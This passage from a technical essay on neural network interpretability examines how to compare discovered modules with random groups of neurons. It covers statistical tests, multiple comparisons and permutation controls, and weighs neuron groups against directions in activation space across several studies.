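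Matching can also be impossible. If a module contains every neuron in the layer with a very large average activity, no similar neurons are left to put in a random group. The module might then be important because of its function or simply because of that activity. Drawing more random groups won't show which, but mean ablation might help.

### How many random groups, and how to draw them

With 19 random groups per module, the lowest p value a module can get is 0.05, which is too high to single out one module among many. In a network with 40 modules, the simplest correction keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5% by requiring a p value of at most 0.05/40 = 0.00125 for each module, which needs at least 799 random groups per module. Nineteen are enough only for a single test of the whole network that combines many modules.

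That test treats the modules' percentiles as independent, but modules in the same layer have dependent percentiles. In the simplest case, a layer has two modules of equal size and the score is a plain sum over neurons. If one module gets more than its share, the other must get less, so if one percentile is p, the other is 1 − p. Fisher's method then produces a false positive about 1.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%, so the dependence makes the test too conservative.

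Positive dependence between the percentiles makes the test too lenient. A network-wide cluster has subclusters in several layers, and something that raises one subcluster's score, such as large weights, may also raise the next one's. If 40 percentiles are really 20 independent values that each occur twice, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 11.5%.

How much this matters depends on the result. For activation-based groups by layer in the CIFAR-10 networks, the p value for the visualisation score is about 10⁻¹²⁰, which no plausible dependence could account for. The four significant results for output entropy have p values between 0.013 and 0.025, so dependence could easily account for any of them. Even a tiny p value rules out only chance, because near-copies and large activations can produce one just as well as real modules can.

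The choice of method adds more comparisons. Hod and colleagues ran 80 tests in their main experiments, and 40 were significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. About two of those 40 would be false positives if the correction worked as intended. They note that it relies on the experiments being independent, but theirs repeatedly test the same networks and often the same groups. For the CIFAR-10 networks, they also tried three numbers of clusters with each of four grouping methods, and they report all twelve combinations, as they should. A researcher who tried twelve independent combinations and kept the best would have a 46% chance of getting at least one result below 0.05 by chance alone. Because these combinations overlap, the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%.

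Random partitions deal with dependence better than separately drawn groups. One shuffles all the neurons in a layer and divides them into groups of the same sizes as the modules, so that every neuron is in exactly one group, as in the real partition. One then computes the Fisher statistic, or any other summary, for the real partition and for each random one, and checks how often a random partition does at least as well. This doesn't require a chi-squared distribution, because the random partitions have the same dependence between groups. In the example with two halves, the false-positive rate would be 5%, as intended. The number of groups to measure is the same as before, since each shuffle provides one random group for every module.

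Shuffling can also match random groups to modules by activation size. If the neurons in a layer are first sorted into bins by activation size and then shuffled only within each bin, every random group will have the same mix of neurons with large and small activations as its module.

### One hundred random groups in a language model

Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, used a different design with more random groups. Liu started with neurons that matter for predicting rare tokens and tested whether they form clusters in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-410M, two language models that are small by current standards.

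Liu replaced each neuron in the last feedforward layer with its average activation and measured how much the prediction error changed, using 25,088 tokens of web text. For common tokens, the neurons' influence fell off smoothly with their rank. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons had more influence than expected from this pattern, and Liu calls them plateau neurons. Liu then correlated their activations across 1,000 contexts, dropped correlations weaker than 0.1, and searched for the division into communities with the highest modularity score Q, using a version of Q that accounts for the signs of the correlations. For comparison, Liu drew 100 random groups of equal size from the full population of neurons.

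| Model | Group | Q | p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | plateau, excitatory | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| | plateau, inhibitory | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| | random | 0.04 | |
| GPT-2 XL | plateau, excitatory | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| | plateau, inhibitory | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| | random | 0.09 | |

The plateau neurons were no more clustered than random neurons, and spectral clustering gave the same result (0.08 against 0.07, p = 0.41). Liu concludes that the model handles rare tokens through neurons distributed across the layer rather than through a module.

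Using 100 random groups is an improvement, since a single group can now reach a p value of about 0.01. But Q is the wrong measure for this conclusion. According to the description of the method, the graph contains only the neurons of the group under test, so Q measures how well the group splits into smaller communities. If all the plateau neurons had a correlation of 0.8 with one another, they would form one tight module, and the best possible Q would be 0 because they would all lie in a single community. A low Q is therefore what one would expect if the plateau neurons were a module. A better measure would be the average correlation between the group's neurons, compared with the same average in random groups.

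The groups are also small, and the values of Q have standard deviations of about 0.05, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Liu acknowledges that the results are correlational and cover only parts of two model families. The study is useful here mainly as a reminder that a good set of random groups doesn't make up for a measure that doesn't fit the question.

### A protocol for a sound comparison

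For an image classifier, researchers could combine these precautions as follows.

1. *Fix the choices in advance.* Choose one grouping method, one number of clusters and one main score before measuring anything, and report all other combinations as exploratory. Train at least five copies of the network, because many modules in one network are evidence about that network only.

2. *Merge near-copies.* Treat neurons whose activations have a correlation above, say, 0.95 as one unit, both in the clustering and in the random groups. Modules that shrink to a single unit drop out, just as one-neuron subclusters do in Hod and colleagues' test. In ablation, remove all the neurons of a unit together, so that random groups also lose every copy.

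3. *Separate selection from scoring.* Build the groups with one set of images and score them with another. Include at least one score that doesn't measure what the clustering optimised. For activation-based groups, this could be the effect on the output.

4. *Remove scale from the scores.* Use C(G) for feature visualisation, and compute the same average on real photographs. For ablation, replace activations with their averages and report the results with zeros alongside.

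5. *Draw two sets of 999 random partitions.* In one, shuffle the whole layer. In the other, shuffle only within bins of neurons with similar activation size, average activity and connection strength. Splitting a layer of 64 channels in half on each property gives eight bins of about eight channels each. Report how many modules have too few similar neurons outside them for a fair match.

6. *Test the partition as a whole.* If b of the 999 random partitions do at least as well as the real one, the p value is (b + 1)/1,000. The average percentile is the better summary if the claim is about the typical module, and the Fisher statistic is better if the aim is to find a few good ones. Report the size of the difference too.

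7. *Run the same procedure on controls with a known answer.* These include an untrained copy of the network and a network built from separate parts.

8. *Ask people.* Take a random sample of modules, with one matched random group for each, and run a blind test of how well people's descriptions predict new responses.

This needs about 100 times as many measurements as 19 random groups per module. That is feasible for small networks, but at the scale of ImageNet, 100 optimisation steps for every group would take a lot of compute. At that scale, 199 partitions of each type would be enough to test the whole partition, with a smallest possible p value of 0.005, and the larger number would be necessary only for claims about individual modules.

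The pattern of results would also help explain any advantage. If modules beat fully shuffled partitions but not those shuffled within bins, the clustering has mostly sorted neurons by scale, activity or connection strength. If the advantage disappears when the researchers merge near-copies, it comes from duplication. If it survives both the within-bin comparison and the merging, but people still can't describe the modules better than the matched groups, the neurons belong together in some way that matters for how the network works but doesn't make them easier to understand.

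## Groups of neurons or directions in activation space

Hod and colleagues treat a module as a set of neurons, so their tests can miss functions that don't line up with neurons. In their small convolutional networks, no clustering method found modules with significantly higher visualisation scores than random groups. This may be because the networks have no modules or because no grouping of neurons can isolate them.

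### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and passes on two independent quantities, f and g. Later layers answer one question from the sign of f and another from the sign of g. If one neuron carried f and the other carried g, each would be a perfect module. But training could just as well produce a layer in which the two quantities are rotated by 45 degrees:

a₁ = (f − g)/√2

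a₂ = (f + g)/√2

Later layers can still recover f as (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and g as (a₂ − a₁)/√2, so the network's answers to both questions are always correct. But if we set a₁ to zero, both formulas give (f + g)/2. If f and g have the same bell-shaped distribution around zero, the sign of this sum matches the sign of f 75% of the time, and the sign of g equally often. Removing the other neuron instead also reduces accuracy to 75% on both questions.

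To remove f alone, we undo the rotation, set f to zero and rotate back. The network then does no better than guessing on the first question but still answers the other one correctly.

| Removed | Accuracy on f | Accuracy on g |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 100% | 100% |
| either neuron | 75% | 75% |
| the direction for f | 50% | 100% |
| the direction for g | 100% | 50% |

Comparing one neuron with another chosen at random would reveal nothing here, although the two functions are completely separate.

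A layer like this needn't be hard to understand. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, gives the example of word vectors, in which different directions represent properties such as "gender" and "plural". Each property can involve many neurons, but a researcher can study the properties one at a time.

### Reordering, rotation and linear maps

Saha and colleagues looked for such directions in recurrent networks, image models and language models in a study of October 2026. They multiply the activations h of a layer with D neurons by a D × D matrix Q and divide the result into three parts:

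z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res]

z_A should carry function A and z_B function B, while z_res holds everything else. To remove function A, the method sets z_A to zero and multiplies the result by the inverse of Q to get back neuron activations.

They allow three kinds of matrix:

- *Reordering.* Q only changes the order of the neurons, so z_A is an ordinary group of neurons.
- *Rotation.* Q satisfies QᵀQ = I, which means that it preserves all lengths and angles. The directions for A and B are at right angles to each other.
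- *Bounded linear map.* Q can be any invertible matrix whose condition number, the ratio of its strongest stretching to its weakest, stays below a limit. The directions for A and B can be at any angle.

These levels are nested. A reordering is a special case of a rotation (if we count mirror images as rotations), and a rotation is a special case of a linear map.

The last level can matter when, for example, a₁ = f + 0.6g and a₂ = 0.8g, and later layers recover f as a₁ − 0.75a₂. Setting a₁ to zero removes f and leaves g intact, but setting a₂ to zero removes g and also changes the recovered f to f + 0.6g. A linear map separates the two functions completely, but no rotation does, because their directions are not at right angles.

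Finding Q requires knowing what the two functions are. For the recurrent networks, which process their input in steps and feed their state from each step into the next, Saha and colleagues train Q together with two linear readouts. One must produce the right answers to task A from z_A alone, and the other must do the same for task B from z_B. The loss is the sum of the two errors plus a term that keeps Q within the permitted level. This makes each part sufficient for its task, but doesn't directly require that removing it leave performance on the other task intact.

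They test that separately with the *double-dissociation index*:

DDI = max(0, min(Δ_A, Δ_B) − max(δ_A, δ_B))

Here Δ_A and Δ_B are the drops in accuracy on each task from removing its own part, and δ_A and δ_B are the drops from removing the other task's part. In the two-neuron layer, removing neurons gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, while removing the directions for f and g gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The highest possible value for two yes-or-no questions is 0.5, because guessing still gives 50% accuracy.

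### Recurrent networks

The main experiment used recurrent networks of 256 neurons, with each network trained on 11 tasks from neuroscience. In one task, called Anti, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In another, called DM1, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. According to Saha and colleagues, these two tasks share no computational requirements.

They trained some networks with the activation function softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others with tanh, which maps every total to a value between −1 and 1. They measured how much each neuron's activity varied during each task. By their criterion, 74% of the neurons in softplus networks specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

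| What the researchers removed | DDI, softplus | DDI, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by how their activity varied | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Neurons chosen by the best reordering found | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Subspaces found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Subspaces found by a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Groups of neurons separate the tasks well in softplus networks but hardly at all in tanh networks, so a researcher who tested only neurons in a tanh network would conclude that it isn't modular.

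Another experiment used ten tanh networks that receive motion and colour inputs at the same time and output a judgement about one or the other, depending on a signal. Neither reorderings nor rotations separated the two functions. With 15-dimensional subspaces found by linear maps, the index was 0.277, out of a maximum of about 0.37. The maximum is this low because the intact networks are right about 87% of the time and guessing is right 50% of the time.

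Saha and colleagues also found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and the one that best predicted colour. Each explained about three quarters of the variation, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A direction can therefore contain a lot of information about a function without being necessary for it.

### Image and language models

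For image models, the two functions were content (what a picture shows) and style (its colours, textures and artistic rendering). Saha and colleagues rendered 800 photographs in 800 styles, producing 640,000 training images. Each image had partners with the same content in other styles and partners with the same style but other content. The search for Q rewarded similarity between an image and its content partner in z_A, relative to unrelated images, and between the image and its style partner in z_B.

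They tested the result on 10,000 new images, made by combining 100 photographs with 100 styles. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in each subspace. The style ratio is the share of neighbours with the same style in the style subspace, divided by that share in the content subspace. The content ratio is the share of neighbours with the same content in the content subspace, divided by that share in the style subspace. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

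| Model | Ratio | Reordering | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base | style | 1.10 | 7.23 | 16.08 |
| | content | 1.02 | 2.56 | 5.26 |
| ResNet18 | style | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| | content | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

Most of the models gave results similar to those of Swin-Base, an image transformer. In VGG-16, the linear map gave ratios of 11.1 and 3.8. The ResNets were the main exception. No level separated content from style well in them, so looking at directions instead of neurons doesn't guarantee a positive result.

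For language models, the functions were grammar and meaning. The search for Q used 3,900 pairs of sentences with the same meaning and, for each pair, a generated sentence with the same grammatical structure but different words. Test scores range from 0, if both subspaces find the right kind of partner equally often, to 1, if only the intended subspace does. In GPT-2 XL, the nearest-neighbour scores for grammar and meaning were both 0 with reorderings, 0.85 and 0.48 with rotations, and 0.95 and 0.79 with linear maps. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the score for meaning is partly due to shared vocabulary, because paraphrases often use the same words.

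These results are weaker than those for recurrent networks because they rely on retrieval. Saha and colleagues didn't remove the content subspace and check whether an image model stopped recognising objects, though they suggest this as a next step. This test matters because, in their own motion and colour experiment, a direction that contained plenty of information turned out to be unnecessary. The image and language results show that linear maps can separate two kinds of information, but not that the models process them separately.

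### Could the search create the separation?

Higher scores at more flexible levels are partly guaranteed. Each level includes the less flexible ones, so the best linear map must separate two functions at least as well as the best rotation, and the best rotation at least as well as the best reordering. A rotation of 256 neurons has 32,640 adjustable numbers, and a general linear map has 65,536. Saha and colleagues also started the search for linear maps from the best rotation. During training, they saved the version with the largest falls in accuracy on the intended tasks, according to an approximate measure. The rise from 0.08 to 0.47 is therefore less surprising than if the three searches were equally flexible.

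A fair control needs the same freedom. One option is to remove random subspaces of equal dimension, and another is to run the same search on arbitrary tasks. An appendix by Saha and colleagues reports versions of both for the ten motion and colour networks:

| Matrix | Mean DDI |
|---|---|
| Learned from the true answers | 0.261 |
| Random orientation, same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |
| Learned from shuffled answers | 0.010 |

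The controls were 100 random matrices for each learned one and five repeats of the search per network with shuffled answers. No control had an index as high as that of the learned matrix in the same network.

The random matrices are a weak control, for the same reason that a random mask is a weak control for a trained one. On average, a random 15-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional space contains only about 6% of the squared length of any given direction, so removing it is unlikely to do much damage whether or not the network has modules. Shuffling the answers is a better control because the search has the same freedom but nothing consistent to learn. It shows that the search can't turn noise into modules, but it doesn't rule out that the search would find modules for any two learnable tasks.

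The 11-task networks provide good evidence that the search doesn't separate everything it is given. Saha and colleagues ran it on DM1 paired with a version that has a delay between the stimuli, and with a version that requires the network to ignore some of its input. The two tasks in each pair share most of their computation. Even with the most favourable settings, the index never exceeded 0.052 in softplus networks or 0.002 in tanh networks.

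But the appendix reports no tests with random subspaces or shuffled answers for the 11-task networks, which produced the main result. That result also comes from only one pair of unrelated tasks, out of 55 possible pairs. Another useful test would divide the trials of a single task into two arbitrary sets and search for a subspace for each. The network presumably handles both sets the same way, so the index should be close to zero.

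For Swin-Base, shuffling the content and style labels brought the ratios close to 1. The search also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category, which is the expected result because the content determines the category. These controls don't include an untrained network. Styles already differ in colour and texture in the pixels, so part of the separation might exist before training.

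### Separable but not explained

A subspace that supports one task and not another is specialised, but people may still be unable to explain how it works. The researcher supplies its label, as with task masks. Knowing that 15 directions support judgements about motion doesn't reveal what each one contributes, and every direction can involve all 256 neurons.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether people understand directions better than neurons. The first version was titled *Local vs distributed representations*. A March 2026 revision covers 481 participants and 16,835 responses.

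The researchers started with 80 neurons from each of two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that excited it most and recorded the activations A of its whole layer. They then used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates these activations as

A ≈ ZDᵀ

where no entry of Z or D is negative. Each column of D is a direction, and Z gives the strength of each direction in each image. Of ten such directions, they chose the one that was most often the strongest in the 300 images.

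Participants did the two-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, with nine strongly exciting images and nine contrast images for each neuron or direction.

| Network and test | Correct, directions | Correct, neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard contrast | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, contrast with similar kinds of object | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| ResNet50, optimised images added (2024 version) | 80.0% | 74.1% |
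| VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Directions did better every time, by 4 to 9 percentage points, and their advantage grew in deeper layers. For the second row, the researchers looked for contrast images of similar objects to stop participants from succeeding by elimination, though they say this was only partly successful.

The choice between neurons and directions also affected the comparison of the two networks. People did about equally well on the neurons of ResNet50 and VGG16, but better on the directions of ResNet50. To explain this, Colin and colleagues measured how closely each direction d in a layer of p neurons lines up with a single neuron:

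(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂)/(√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The result is 1 for a single neuron and 0 for an equal mixture of all neurons. The directions in ResNet50 were further from single neurons than those in VGG16, so a test of neurons puts ResNet50 at a disadvantage.

Evidence that the networks rely more on these directions is less consistent between the paper's versions. In the 2024 version, hiding the relevant parts of an image reduced the network's score more for directions than for neurons. The revision estimates importance from gradients instead and finds no difference in ResNet50.

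The study compares single directions with single neurons, and has no condition with random directions. Factorisation looks for patterns that recur in the activations, so we should expect its directions to be more coherent than neurons chosen without such a search. A comparison with random combinations of the same number of neurons would show how much of the advantage comes from the search. The two-choice task is also a limited measure, and Colin and colleagues describe it as a loose proxy for interpretability. Their later tasks, in which people locate a feature and describe it, would be a better basis for this comparison.

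### Directions made of a few neurons

A direction that involves only a few neurons is also a weighted group of neurons. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) look for such directions in language models. They factorise the activations inside a block, allowing neurons to have negative weights but not allowing a direction to have negative strength in a text. They then keep only the largest weights in each direction. A neuron can belong to many of these groups, whereas the partitions of Hod and colleagues put each neuron in only one.

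To test whether a group responds to a recognisable concept, GPT-4o-mini describes the texts that activate it most, then writes five new sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. The score is

ln(mean similarity on concept sentences / mean similarity on neutral sentences)

where similarity measures how closely the activations match the group's direction. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, more than 75% of the groups had a positive score. They did about as well as the features of large, publicly available sparse autoencoders, and better than autoencoders trained on the same data with the same number of features.

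Shafran and colleagues also amplified each group while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated whether the continuation expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The groups did better than sparse autoencoders and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples. On 50 examples, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

The weekday example shows why overlapping groups can be useful. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the neurons shared by all seven days raised every weekday name's score (before conversion to probabilities) by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered the other days' scores in 40 of 42 cases. A method that assigns each neuron to only one group could find the shared neurons or attach them to a single day, but it couldn't represent "Monday" as the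 shared neurons plus a few specific to that day.

The main text compares the groups with other methods but not with random groups of neurons, so it doesn't show how much better they are than random ones. The steering test also keeps each group's best result from 14 combinations of strength and sign, which would raise a random group's score too. Testing random groups with the same number of neurons, the same weights and the same 14 attempts would measure the difference.

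For subspaces, the corresponding control is a random subspace of the same layer that has equal dimension and accounts for a similar share of the variation in the layer's activations. If the activations barely varied within the random subspace, the other subspace would easily seem more interpretable. Researchers could then run a blind test of people's descriptions of both kinds of subspace. None of the studies above includes this comparison.

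### The case for groups of neurons

Saha and colleagues' method requires a researcher to name two functions and collect examples that separate them. Clustering needs no labels and can group neurons whose function nobody has thought of. The factorisation methods share this advantage, but they need activations from a large set of inputs, while clustering by weights needs only the network. Groups of neurons are also simpler to remove than directions, and the set of possible random groups is clearly defined.

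Individual neurons also have a special role in some networks. If a layer had no activation function, we could rotate its activations and reverse the rotation in the next layer's weights without changing what the network computes, so there would be no reason to prefer neurons over other directions. This is nearly true of tanh networks, because tanh is almost a straight line for small totals. ReLU and softplus treat positive and negative totals very differently, so the same rotation would change what the network computes much more. This may explain why groups of neurons worked so much better in the softplus networks.

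The networks that Hod and colleagues tested also use ReLU, so groups of neurons were a reasonable choice. But ReLU doesn't guarantee that functions line up with neurons, since ResNet50 uses it too and people still understood the directions in its layers better than its neurons. The finding that functions line up with neurons more closely in VGG16 than in ResNet50 may be relevant to the ablation results, where modules had a clear advantage in VGG-16 but not in ResNet18. Two families of networks are too few to establish a connection, but researchers could check for one with little extra work by measuring this alignment in every network whose modules they compare with random groups.
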